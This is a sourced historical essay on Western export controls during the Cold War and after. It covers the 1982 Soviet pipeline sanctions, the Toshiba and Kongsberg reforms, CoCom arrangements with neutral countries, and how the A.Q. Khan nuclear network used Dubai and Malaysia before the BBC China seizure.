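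Officials argued for months about closing this gap. The CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), an interagency paper from February, gives both sides. Commerce Department specialists said that only extending the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries and licensees could block or delay the pipeline. The State Department replied that this would divide the alliance during a recession and that the legal authority over licensees was "murky". The allies already suspected Washington of using Poland as an excuse to attack a project it disliked. The Treasury was willing to impose any control that could work, but warned that allied courts might make this one unenforceable.

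On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to subsidiaries and licensees anyway. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the aim was reconciliation in Poland. The new rules took effect on 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982), and applied even to contracts that European companies had already signed.

CoCom had not listed pipeline compressors, and the European governments wanted the project. The gas would make them less dependent on Middle Eastern oil, and equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might reach $10 billion to $15 billion in a few years. American officials warned that Moscow could threaten to cut off the gas. West Germany said it had reserves and other suppliers it could use if that happened, though the other buyers were less prepared.

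France defied the ban openly. Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline* reports that on 22 July the French government ordered a company to supply American-designed technology for the pipeline, saying it could not accept the "unilateral measures" of June. In August it ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, so the subsidiary had to break either French law or American rules.

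Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which lets a minister forbid companies in Britain to obey foreign trade restrictions. Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, gave such an order to John Brown and three other companies in August. By September, workers in Scotland were loading John Brown's equipment onto a Soviet freighter while Washington prepared penalties against the firm, according to a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive.

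Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of another Texas company, had refused to deliver geophones, which oil prospectors use, because they were bound for the Soviet Union. On 17 September, as the Treasury had feared, a district court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them. The court reasoned that Sensor was a Dutch company, so its American ownership did not give Washington authority over it. It also found that the sale would not affect the United States directly enough to justify such authority.

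Washington barred companies that had supplied the pipeline from receiving American oil and gas equipment and technology. The penalty was narrow and could not stop deliveries that European governments had ordered the companies to make. It also fell on companies that had obeyed the law where they operated, and no French minister would have called Dresser-France's conduct criminal. A Japanese minister could say that of Toshiba Machine because it had lied to its own government.

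### The grain sales

American grain sales to the Soviet Union made the demand on Europe harder to defend. On 30 July, six weeks after extending the ban, Reagan announced that he would seek to extend the grain agreement for another year and perhaps sell more. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1982), he said that an earlier grain embargo had failed because other countries had stepped in to sell, and that he would not make American farmers bear the burden of the policy alone. He also argued that buying grain used up Soviet hard currency, whereas his officials objected to the pipeline partly because it would earn some.

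The currency argument identified a real difference, but it mattered less to European governments than the first two arguments, which they could have made about their own workers. The Soviet Union might well get compressors elsewhere too. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee on the day of the grain announcement that the embargo was unlikely to delay the pipeline much, whereas the administration had estimated a delay of up to two years. Gas from the pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984, about when Soviet planners had intended.

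### How the ban ended

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. He said in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982) that the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. They would also strengthen existing controls on strategic goods, monitor financial dealings with the Soviet Union and try to align their export credit policies. Four days earlier, he had written in his diary that the agreement was "more effective than our pipe line sanctions" (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*).

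Reporters suggested to him that he had caved in and that the Europeans had given up almost nothing, as a transcript in the Reagan Library (1982) shows. France announced that it was not a party to the agreement, according to *Saturday November 13, 1982* (1982), a digest of that day's *New York Times*. The reporters were mostly right about the pipeline, since the existing contracts stood. The promise to tighten controls on strategic goods was worth more, because it concerned goods the allies already agreed were dangerous. But Washington could have asked for that promise without first starting a dispute over compressors.

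The dispute may also have cost American suppliers future sales, though people disagreed about how much. Bryen said American companies lost no business, because European licensees had already been making the compressors. Commerce Department officials had warned beforehand that foreign customers would look for parts and technology free of American restrictions. Don Bonker, a congressman who wanted fewer controls, thought this was happening more generally by 1987. He wrote in *The Politics of East-West Trade* (Bonker 1987) that American claims over re-exports reached even a product with a five-dollar American chip inside, and that many foreign firms bought elsewhere. If he was right, such claims gradually reduce the dependence on American suppliers that makes them enforceable.

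### Threatening a government

A controlling state can also penalize the ally itself. The Battle Act of 1951 did this by threatening to end American aid. The cut-off was automatic for arms and atomic materials, but for other strategic goods the president could continue the aid if ending it would clearly harm American security.

Presidents relied on that exception. In 1952 Denmark delivered a tanker to the Soviet Union under an earlier contract, and President Truman continued American aid to Denmark. He later did the same for Britain, France and Italy. Each time, cutting off an ally that the United States was arming against the Soviet Union would have helped the Soviet Union more than the shipment did. The allies could see this too, so the threat of losing aid gave them little reason to break a contract they felt bound to honour, though it could still give them a reason to refuse a new order.

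In 1987 members of Congress revived the idea with several bills that would have restricted an allied country's access to American technology, military aid and arms sales if Washington decided that the country was running its export controls badly. The administration objected that the United States would be judging on its own a system that depended on agreement. It also feared that exporters would use written standards as a guide to avoiding punishment. Its position paper recommended keeping the standards vague and "holding out the possibility" of severe retribution. That would have kept the threat without a fixed rule like the one that forced Truman to announce each exception. But a threat that is never carried out eventually loses its force, and in 1987 Congress was the only part of the government that seemed ready to act.

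### Did the threat produce the reforms?

The sanctions themselves cannot have produced the reforms in Japan and Norway, though the threat of them may have. They took effect on 28 December 1988, under an executive order reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. Japan had passed its law more than fifteen months earlier and Norway about a year earlier.

The best evidence that it did comes from July 1987. Hajime Tamura, Japan's trade minister, made an emergency trip to Washington after the Senate vote and called the sale an "unforgivable criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says*. He brought a list of reforms and said he hoped Congress would drop the sanctions. MITI had announced on 30 June that it would increase its licensing officers from ten to fifteen. In Washington, Tamura promised to increase the staff overseeing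 export controls from 40 to 80. These figures may not cover the same jobs, but the offer had clearly grown. Japan's cabinet approved the new law two weeks later.

Norway's timetable fits this explanation less well. Its government referred Kongsberg to prosecutors in February, appointed a commission on export controls in May and announced its new law on 16 June, all before the Senate voted. Norway was already under some pressure, because American officials had hinted at penalties, but it did not need the Senate's ban to make it act.

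The effect of embarrassment is harder to separate from that of the threat, because both began with the same newspaper stories. MITI imposed its first penalties in May, after the press reports and before the Senate vote, but Congress was already taking an interest by then. The resignations at the top of Toshiba suggest that public disgrace mattered a good deal in Japan, although they also helped the company's case in Washington.

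Trade tension made the threat more believable. Congress was angry about Japan's trade surplus and already had a trade bill it could attach sanctions to. Clyde Prestowitz, a former American trade negotiator, told The Christian Science Monitor that the case had become a focus for "scattered feelings" against Japan. Time reported that Tokyo gave American builders access to public works projects after another threat of sanctions, in the same week that the negotiators settled the Toshiba sanctions. But Norway had no comparable trade dispute with the United States and reformed at least as quickly, so trade tension cannot be the main cause in both countries.

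Both allies also had good reason to fear quieter Soviet submarines, which helps explain why the two governments went further than Congress asked. Japan agreed to joint anti-submarine research, which the American and Japanese navies began in Hawaii at the end of July. The submarine threat does not explain why Tokyo changed its mind in 1987, because Japan had just as much reason for fear in 1986, when it was denying everything. A shared interest of this kind was largely missing in 1982, when European governments thought the pipeline would make their energy supply safer.

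The threat of sanctions probably made Japan's reforms faster and larger, and probably mattered less in Norway. In both countries it pushed governments towards measures they could defend to voters as being in their interest. Imposing the sanctions afterwards does not seem to have undone the reforms, though the administration had warned that it might. It may have frightened other exporters, but nobody can tell how much.

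For later cases, the 1988 act gave governments a clearer reason to reform. If a foreign firm broke its own country's CoCom rules and gave the Soviet bloc a serious military advantage as a result, both the firm and its parent would lose federal contracts and access to the American market for two to five years. The parent could escape the penalty if it had not known of the violation and its government had an effective control system at the time. If the government and the firm both improved their controls afterwards, the president could reduce the parent's penalty, but the parent would still lose federal contracts for at least two years. Large companies therefore had a reason to press their own governments for better export controls. The sanctions on Toshiba and Kongsberg contained no such clause, so they gave neither parent any relief for the reforms that Japan and Norway had already made.

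## Getting countries outside the agreement to control what passes through them

Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, Finland and Singapore, unlike Japan and Norway, had not agreed to CoCom's rules, and a trader there could often resell Western technology to the Soviet bloc without committing an offence. The United States needed these governments' help and usually got some, provided they did not have to admit to giving it.

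### The understandings of 1951

In the early 1950s, Czechoslovak officials worked hard to buy embargoed goods through Sweden and Switzerland, according to *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019), a history of the European neutrals and the embargo. Both countries could also make many of these goods themselves. That weakened CoCom from within, because its European members did not want to embargo goods that communist countries could buy elsewhere.

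In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods. The United States wanted limits on Swedish-made goods too, so it restricted and delayed supplies of strategic materials until Sweden gave way. In June 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, a senior Swedish official. Sweden promised not to re-export American strategic goods and to avoid, where possible, selling its own to the Soviet bloc. The Americans had also directly pressed SKF, a Swedish maker of ball bearings, which cut its trade with the bloc further than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

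Switzerland offered to hold its strategic exports to the "normal" level of 1949–1950, so that Swiss firms would not profit from the embargo. Britain and France were satisfied, but the United States wanted tighter limits and blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods to get them. Harold Linder led an American delegation to Bern that July. In a telegram of 3 July, the US State Department's negotiators reported that the proposed Swiss quotas included $1 million of goods such as nickel and diamonds, which Switzerland did not produce and would have been re-exporting. The Americans called the Swiss idea of normal trade "wholly unacceptable". According to a State Department telegram the next day, Linder asked for a quota of zero, and the Swiss replied that an embargo was "impossible" for a country in their position.

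The two negotiators settled on a lower, "essential" level of trade, which was still somewhat more than CoCom's rules allowed. The Hotz–Linder agreement, named after them, was oral. The historian Sacha Zala told Swissinfo (2024) that avoiding a formal treaty let Switzerland preserve its neutrality on paper while in effect siding with the West.

Finland and Austria had less room to cooperate. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, and Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. CoCom let both countries buy what they needed for normal peacetime use and watched the shipments closely. American screening committees in Helsinki and Vienna checked deliveries with the secret help of local officials. The Finns were willing to block re-exports of Western goods, but they refused to stop selling Finnish-made tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. The Austrian government lost much of its ability to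 monitor trade when it liberalized imports and exports in December 1955.

These arrangements relied on officials who were willing to help quietly and gave customs officers little law to apply to suspicious shipments.

### The VAX computers

In 1983 smugglers nearly got an advanced American computer, a VAX made by Digital Equipment Corporation, to the Soviet Union through South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. According to The Press' *Computer probe* (1983), Digital had apparently delivered the equipment to South Africa, and someone there sent it north by sea.

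That November the Swedish container ship *Elgaren* was due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that American officials gave the West Germans only a day's warning that the ship was carrying contraband for the Soviet Union. After it docked, a judge refused a search warrant because he thought the evidence was too weak. Three appeals judges reversed him as the ship's departure approached, and the authorities seized the cargo.

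More of the equipment reached Sweden, where police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg over a weekend. On Monday 21 November they stopped the shipment an hour before it was to leave for the Soviet Union, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). The Swedish government then had to decide whether it could send the computer back to the United States.

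American officials exaggerated when they described the equipment as a complete missile guiding system. The VAX was a general-purpose computer, though weapons designers could have used one. The Defense Department later swapped seized VAXes with the Air Force for an old IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

The seizures depended on a tip-off and on judges and police acting within hours. In early 1986, a panel convened by the US National Academies to study export controls sent delegations to eleven countries. Its *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* describe how weak the law was in such cases. Most governments had neither the staff nor much wish to open goods passing through under customs bond, and West German law limited what officials could do with them. In countries outside CoCom, the United States could often only ask for a delay while someone looked for legal grounds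 to stop the shipment.

Sweden had few laws that applied to diversion. The diverters were mostly people who set up Swedish companies solely to resell Western technology to the Warsaw Pact, and rarely the country's large manufacturers.

Diverters could also work inside CoCom countries. Between 1981 and 1983, the West German businessman Richard Mueller bought two other VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary, according to Time. He had been on a government list of forbidden customers since 1981, so he bought them through a firm he controlled, and they then went missing.

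In the summer of 1986, about $11 million worth of computers and related equipment went through Austria to East Germany in two shipments. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that American officials thought the equipment had probably ended up in the Soviet Union, but that no one had broken the law. Austria had adopted new export controls at the end of 1984, and it is unclear why they did not apply.

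### The bargain in section 5(k)

By 1986 CoCom's members had a list of about thirty outside countries to approach, and they divided the work among themselves. They called this the Third Country Initiative. National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of a second panel, sets out what they asked of each country:

- to issue import certificates and verify deliveries
- to control re-exports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries
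- to control exports of its own goods of the same kinds
- to help check buyers before a licence was issued and goods after they were shipped
- to cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods changing ships

The United States offered countries outside CoCom easier licensing in return for export restrictions. Under section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, reprinted in the US Code's *National security controls* (2015), American officials could negotiate restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's. If a country agreed, the Commerce Department had to license exports to that country in the same way as exports to CoCom members. A neutral country could therefore qualify without joining CoCom or endorsing its lists.

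Austrian officials said that accepting CoCom's lists in full was politically impossible for a neutral country. Instead, under its 1984 controls, Austria applied to each shipment whatever restrictions the country of origin had placed on it. It could then enforce an American re-export rule without calling the rule its own.

American officials divided the reward into nine benefits and granted them in stages, often several on the same day. By December 1990 the main ones had gone to these countries:

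| Benefit | Switzerland | Finland | Austria | Sweden | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies can buy controlled goods without individual licences | 1987 | 1988 | 1987 | 1987 | 1987 |
| Washington decides licence applications within 15 days, or 30 if it needs longer | 1987 | 1987 | 1988 | | |
| Firms can re-export less advanced goods to China without American consent | 1987 | 1988 | 1987 | | |
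| Distributors can receive more advanced goods under one bulk licence | 1986 | 1988 | | | |
| Firms can re-export most controlled goods to CoCom countries without American consent | 1989 | 1989 | | | |
| Firms can buy goods that CoCom did not review in full without individual licences | 1989 | 1989 | | | |

Five of the roughly thirty countries had received some benefits, and only Switzerland and Finland had received nearly all of them. Austria expected to catch up with those two by the end of 1990. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country's first two benefits were due in late 1990.

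In 1988 Congress promised a larger reward. Countries inside CoCom, or outside it with a 5(k) agreement, could buy most American goods without a licence if the Commerce Department certified their export controls as effective. To qualify, a country needed adequate penalties, technical experts to review applications, trained investigators, documents that tracked goods and a way to share information about violations. By the time the second panel reported in 1991, the department had not certified any country, not even America's closest allies.

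### How the paperwork worked and failed

An Austrian firm that wanted to buy an American computer first asked its government for an import certificate, the same promise not to re-export that CoCom's members used among themselves. The firm sent the certificate to the American seller, who submitted it with an export licence application. When the computer arrived, Austrian officials issued a delivery verification, which went back to the seller as proof for the American authorities. To resell the computer abroad, the firm needed Austrian permission and usually American re-export consent.

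Each document depended on someone declaring an import. In Hong Kong, goods that stayed on the same ship, or went briefly into a bonded warehouse before returning to the ship, legally counted as neither imports nor exports, and officials did not examine them. Austrian customs officers could stop mislabelled goods in transit, but said they could not find "needles in the haystack" without a tip-off.

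A delivery verification also proved only that goods had arrived. Preventing diversion after that depended on re-export controls, and the United States was the only CoCom member that required buyers to get its consent before reselling goods abroad. The others expected the importing country's export controls to be enough. Japan, for instance, used import certificates but made little or no attempt to check whether goods it sold to Singapore or Hong Kong were re-exported. A diverter could avoid American re-export rules by buying Japanese goods.

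Shell companies created another gap. American businesspeople in Hong Kong told a delegation in 1990 that some trading companies were little more than post office boxes that hid the real buyer. A government that didn't check who was behind such a company could issue it a genuine import certificate. The National Academies' later *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* contains a second set of notes, from the 1990 visits.

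Some neutral countries did monitor sensitive imports. In 1982 Sweden began inspecting the premises of firms that wanted to import sensitive American computers, and it returned every year to confirm that the machines were still there. Falsely described crates from South Africa could still escape those inspections.

Switzerland let foreign governments follow some of its trade while keeping control of its own licensing. If a Swiss firm was re-exporting foreign goods, or exporting Swiss goods with foreign parts, the Swiss government would send a copy of the export licence to the country of origin on request. The Americans requested these copies, known as "Swiss blues", most often. Switzerland handled 20,000 licence applications in 1989, and fewer than 2,000 were for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, so following up the riskiest sales was manageable.

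### What the delegations found in Asia

Singapore told the delegation in 1986 that it had a working system of import certificates and delivery verification. After repeated questions, the delegation concluded that the system was "largely mythical". Companies rarely applied for certificates, the government did not enforce the procedure, and many American firms in Singapore had never heard of it. Diverters could use the port "with virtual impunity", especially for goods from countries other than the United States.

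Singapore's exports were worth three times its gross domestic product, and its government was reluctant to slow them down. About 400 ships a month passed through the harbour, about 40 of them from the Soviet bloc. The American customs attaché responsible for Singapore was based in Bangkok and also covered Thailand and Malaysia.

During the visit, a local newspaper published an article opposing the agreement Washington had drafted, and the delegation thought the timing was deliberate. According to the article, the United States had offered Singapore no better treatment in return for signing, and was asking it to control goods that Singapore was just starting to make and that competitors could sell freely. The article also argued that Singapore did not have the staff or legal powers to monitor goods changing ships in its port, and that India had received easier terms.

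Malaysia had no export controls for national security, although it restricted trade with Israel and South Africa. It was the world's largest assembler of semiconductors, but foreign companies did this work in nine free-trade zones and controlled where the advanced goods went. The delegation thought this was why enforcement had not yet become an issue. Washington was therefore relying on multinational companies to police Malaysian exports, an arrangement that would stop working once local firms started making advanced goods. The delegation thought the government might soon have to deal with the problem, but Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

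Hong Kong had the strongest controls of the three. As a British colony, it followed CoCom's rules and sent London the applications for exports to China and the Soviet bloc. It prosecuted 103 cases between 1985 and 1989, though only two led to prison sentences. Many of the cases involved computers going to Macao, a nearby Portuguese-administered territory. Portugal belonged to CoCom, but Macao had no export controls, and goods moved freely from there into China. Better enforcement in Hong Kong had probably pushed some of the trade to Macao.

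The delegations could not say how much technology leaked through the region, because they received little detail about specific cases. Almost everyone blamed somewhere else: the Japanese and Koreans pointed to Hong Kong and Singapore, people in Hong Kong to Singapore and Indonesia, and Singaporeans to India. In 1990 Taiwan and South Korea presented detailed plans for export controls, but the delegation often saw little evidence that the two governments were carrying them out.

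### Did the reward or the threat do more?

American pressure was the main reason Sweden and Switzerland cooperated in 1951. Both needed American materials and made concessions soon after Washington restricted supplies. But they also feared the Soviet Union. Jensen-Eriksen reports that a British official thought the Swiss were "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", and argues that fear of American retaliation alone cannot explain the neutrals' cooperation.

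Neutrality limited the form of that cooperation more than its substance. International law did not restrict a neutral's trade in a conflict that was not formally a war, but Swiss and Swedish leaders thought that joining CoCom would destroy the credibility of their neutrality. In 1949 the Swiss warned that they would have to deny cooperating if the talks became public. Sweden faced Soviet criticism in the 1980s for "catering" to the Americans. Austrian officials told the 1986 delegation that neutrality kept their country independent and depended on a stable economy, which in turn depended on trade. Exports made up 35 per cent of Austria's national product. A quiet understanding, or a law that applied the exporting country's own restrictions, was much easier for these governments to accept than membership.

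The licensing benefits probably mattered less than American officials hoped. Sweden began checking American computers in 1982 and Austria introduced its controls in 1984, but no neutral country received a benefit until June 1986. The prospect of easier licensing may have encouraged some later improvements. Yet by the end of 1990, Sweden had none of the benefits that the second panel considered valuable, and its firms were still obeying American re-export rules. Swedish companies told the first delegation that they disliked those rules and tried to design American parts out of their products, but considered the American market too important to give up.

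Singapore is better evidence for the incentive. In 1986 it complained that the United States was offering nothing. It received its first two benefits in October 1987, so it had presumably agreed by then to some of what the United States wanted. Both benefits were minor, though, and Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act did not come into force until 2003.

Congress also reduced the value of the U.S. reward in 1988, when it eased licensing for the whole non-communist world and made one of Singapore's two benefits almost redundant. The other CoCom members offered outside countries no comparable advantage and imposed no real penalty for refusing to cooperate. They rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods to those countries in the first place.

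The threat of losing American technology had weakened for the same reason. A Korean source told the delegation that "in dual use technology trade, it is a buyer's market". While Washington held up licences waiting for India to sign an agreement, a company from Norway, a CoCom member, took a large share of the Indian computer market. One source said the delay cost American exporters hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Singapore newspaper, India had agreed to control only technology of American origin, not what it bought from other CoCom countries.

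## Deciding when to watch and when to act: the Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

West German and Swedish officials caught the smuggled VAX computers in 1983 because someone tipped them off in time. Intelligence agencies had information about the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's network but held most of it back for several years. By March 2002, British intelligence had concluded that Khan's associates were running the business from Dubai and making parts in Malaysia. The CIA and Britain's MI6 did not tell the Malaysian police until November 2003, because they wanted to learn who else was buying and selling before revealing how much they knew.

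The centrifuges that Khan sold could enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European enrichment company. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005) reports that he left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers, which he used to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed and building an export business.

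### How the network used each country

Libya placed the network's largest order. Its officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 and that year began receiving deliveries, starting with 20 complete centrifuges of an older model and parts for about 200 more. In September 2000 Libya received two samples of a better model and ordered 10,000. Each machine had about a hundred different parts, so the order came to roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that a plant using these machines could have enriched enough uranium for about ten weapons a year, and that Libya could have assembled it in four or five years. Khan's associates divided the work among about half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East.

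Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organized the sales. He had met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory, according to a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) that relies heavily on Tahir's own statements. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he shipped two containers of used centrifuges from Dubai to Iran, and that the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases and went to an apartment Khan used on his visits.

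The Khan network used Dubai because officials imposed few meaningful controls on goods passing through its free zone. A workshop would send parts to a Dubai company under a false end-user certificate, the document that names the final buyer. The company then repackaged them for Libya. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had come through Dubai, some of it more than once.

In a speech in February 2004, President George W. Bush named one of these companies, SMB Computer, as a front for the network. It belonged to a real computer business, whose salesmen and technicians were bewildered by the speech. The Taipei Times reported that, according to Dubai government records, Tahir had set up SMB Computer in 1981 with a 49 per cent share. His younger brother, who ran the wider SMB Group, said it sold only computers and that Tahir owned none of it.

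Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had supplied Khan since the early days of Pakistan's programme, set up a second company, the trading firm Gulf Technical Industries, in June 2000. Executives at the Malaysian manufacturer said that Tahir claimed to represent Gulf Technical and never mentioned SMB. According to the shipping papers, goods with an August 2002 delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical went to a firm called Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, and the four main consignments went to Aryash Trading Company. A customs officer who had a warning about one of these companies could easily have missed the others.

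Malaysia offered a capable workshop and almost no export controls. Tahir had married a Malaysian in 1998 and gained permanent residency. In 2001 he dropped a plan to make parts in Turkey and ordered them instead from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), which had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Kamaluddin Abdullah, whose father, Abdullah Badawi, became prime minister in late 2003, held a stake in SCOPE's parent, an oil services group. The contract was worth 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the time. Laufer gives $13 million, apparently mistaking ringgit for dollars.

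European engineers supplied most of the expertise. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, joined SCOPE as a full-time consultant in April 2002. He installed British and French machine tools that he had bought through his father and brother. Griffin had earlier written a feasibility study that recommended which machinery to buy. Suppliers in Spain and Italy provided equipment for a workshop in Libya, where the Libyans could make spare parts or anything the network failed to deliver.

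Turkish workshops assembled other parts, and a South African company, Tradefin, built equipment for the plant. Both countries belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so firms there could buy from other members with hardly any checks on how they used the goods.

### Did SCOPE know what it was making?

SCOPE said it thought the parts were for Dubai's oil and gas industry. A representative told the Taipei Times (2004) that the company's engineers lacked the expertise to know what the parts were for, and that it would have no reason to refuse a similar order. American and European officials replied that such sophisticated parts had few uses outside enrichment. Malaysia's nuclear experts looked at photographs of the parts and said they could belong to many kinds of machine.

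These statements are compatible. Someone who knew the whole design would probably have recognized the parts, but a machinist with a drawing of one of them might not have. Tinner also limited what the staff saw. He took back each drawing when a part was finished and erased the files from the factory's computer, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

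Such behaviour should have made the managers curious, but Malaysian law gave them little reason to ask questions. The police accepted the company's account, which may well have been true, though the prime minister's family connection to the company also made it convenient to accept.

The purchase of raw material is a clearer case of a missed warning. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of part-finished aluminium from Bikar Metal Asia, a German-owned firm in Singapore, and the police wrote that none of it was a controlled item. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a June 2002 invoice to Tinner at SCOPE for tubes that appear on international control lists. Another Malaysian company nearby made the tubes into parts. Singapore's export control law had not yet come into force at the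 time of the invoice.

### The *BBC China*

SCOPE sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003. In September American and British intelligence learned that centrifuge parts would leave a Gulf port for Libya aboard the *BBC China*. They told the German government, which contacted the ship's German owner. After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the shipping company ordered it to divert to Taranto in southern Italy. A US Navy ship escorted it there, according to Deutsche Welle's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. American officials credited the seizure to the new Proliferation Security Initiative, although the intelligence behind it was years older.

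According to one account cited by RUSI, on 4 October officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The Malaysian police listed 25,442 parts of nine types, about 2.5 per cent of the number Libya needed.

It is unclear how many other Malaysian parts had already reached Libya. RUSI describes the seized goods as the factory's fourth consignment, so three earlier ones had presumably been shipped. But Laufer puts SCOPE's whole contract at 25,000 parts, which would mean the five containers held everything it had made. Albright and Hinderstein say 15 per cent of the parts destined for Libya came from SCOPE, which would be far more than 25,000 if they are counting individual parts.

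The searchers also missed another container of parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, three months after the country had renounced nuclear weapons. Libya immediately told the Americans and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. IAEA officials said the container had been aboard the *BBC China*, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004), and the agency reported in May that it had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who had seized the ship's cargo.

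These parts more likely came from Turkey than from Malaysia, the origin given in Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004). A Reuters report in the Business Recorder traces them to Turkey, as do Albright and Hinderstein. Tahir also told the Malaysian police that a Turkish supplier's goods had been on the ship and had gone through untouched. The agencies had followed the Malaysian supply chain closely and asked for containers by number, which probably explains why they left a Turkish one aboard. It is unclear where that container spent the next five months.

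Other parts never turned up, and Libyan officials said they had ordered them but not received them. A State Department official suggested that the suppliers had cheated Libya, that someone had returned the parts, or that a third party had them. *The Washington Post*, as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005), reported that American and British officials worried about an unidentified fourth customer.

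### What the agencies knew, and when

The agencies' knowledge of the network grew alongside its deliveries:

| Date | What intelligence agencies and inspectors knew | What the network was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | By the early 1990s Western agencies suspect Pakistani help for Iran; in 1995 inspectors find a memo recording Khan's 1990 offer to Iraq | Sells Iran drawings, parts and about 500 older machines |
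| 1997–1999 | Intermittent clues about sales to several countries | Begins deliveries to Libya |
| 2000 | In April British intelligence links Khan to a customer thought to be Libya; in September it reports plans for mass production | Sends about two dozen machines to North Korea; takes Libya's order for 10,000 |
| 2001 | British intelligence keeps tracking Khan | Sends Libya uranium in the form that centrifuges use; late in the year or early in 2002, supplies a weapon design |
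| 2002 | By March British intelligence knows of the Dubai base and Malaysian production; in July it judges the network central to Libya's weapons programme | Sends the first Malaysian consignment to Dubai in December |
| 2003 | In January British intelligence is particularly worried about Libya's progress; in September it learns of the *BBC China* cargo | Sends the last Malaysian consignment to Dubai in August |

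The known deliveries to Iran had largely ended by 1995, so the decision to keep watching after 2000 cannot explain what Iran gained. Albright and Hinderstein think that without the network, Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and they blame the United States and its allies for ignoring repeated hints. American policy toward Pakistan made the problem worse. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, it needed Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions.

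North Korea is a harder case because it received its machines around 2000, just as the agencies were coming to understand the network. Deliveries may have continued until 2003, though Pakistan says they stopped in 2001. Nobody has recovered the machines. The agencies would have had to act almost at once to prevent the main transfer, but acting earlier than they did might have stopped any later deliveries.

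Most of what Libya received, by contrast, arrived after April 2000. Its government later surrendered the equipment, much of it barely unpacked. The weapon design was a worse loss because drawings are easy to copy, and handing over one set does not prove it was the only one. The network also kept a large digital collection of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals. Albright and Hinderstein worry that copies could help someone start a new network.

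### The case for waiting

American intelligence officials had chosen to watch Khan before, with poor results. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Laufer, they twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him so they could keep monitoring him. Western agencies then apparently did not notice when he went from buying for Pakistan to selling to others in the mid-1980s. They had assumed that he was working only on his own country's bomb.

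Watching the network was far more productive after 2000. By the time of the seizure, Western agencies had informants inside it. British officials put off action because they wanted to understand the network's full extent and the nuclear programmes of Khan's other customers. They used the extra time to identify more people in the supply chain, the banks the network used and the companies that shipped its goods. Arresting Khan alone might not have ended the business, which the Malaysian police described as a loose collection of middlemen without a rigid hierarchy.

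Waiting also made the seizure more useful. The five containers that Khan's associates had packed were evidence the Americans and British could show to other governments without revealing all their sources. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled telling Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in early 2004, "We know so much about this that we're going to go public with it". Pakistan soon detained Khan, although the government had been reluctant to arrest him and most Pakistanis regarded him as a national hero.

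The effect on Libya is less certain. Colonel Gaddafi's government was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain and had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s. Dawn reported that one senior American official said the seizure seemed to speed up the talks, while another thought it hard to reach a definite conclusion. IAEA officials believed that Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment to show good faith, which fits poorly with the British account that intelligence had tracked the goods from Malaysia. The seizure probably hastened a decision that Libya was already close to making, and detailed intelligence then made it hard for Libyan officials to hide equipment from inspectors.

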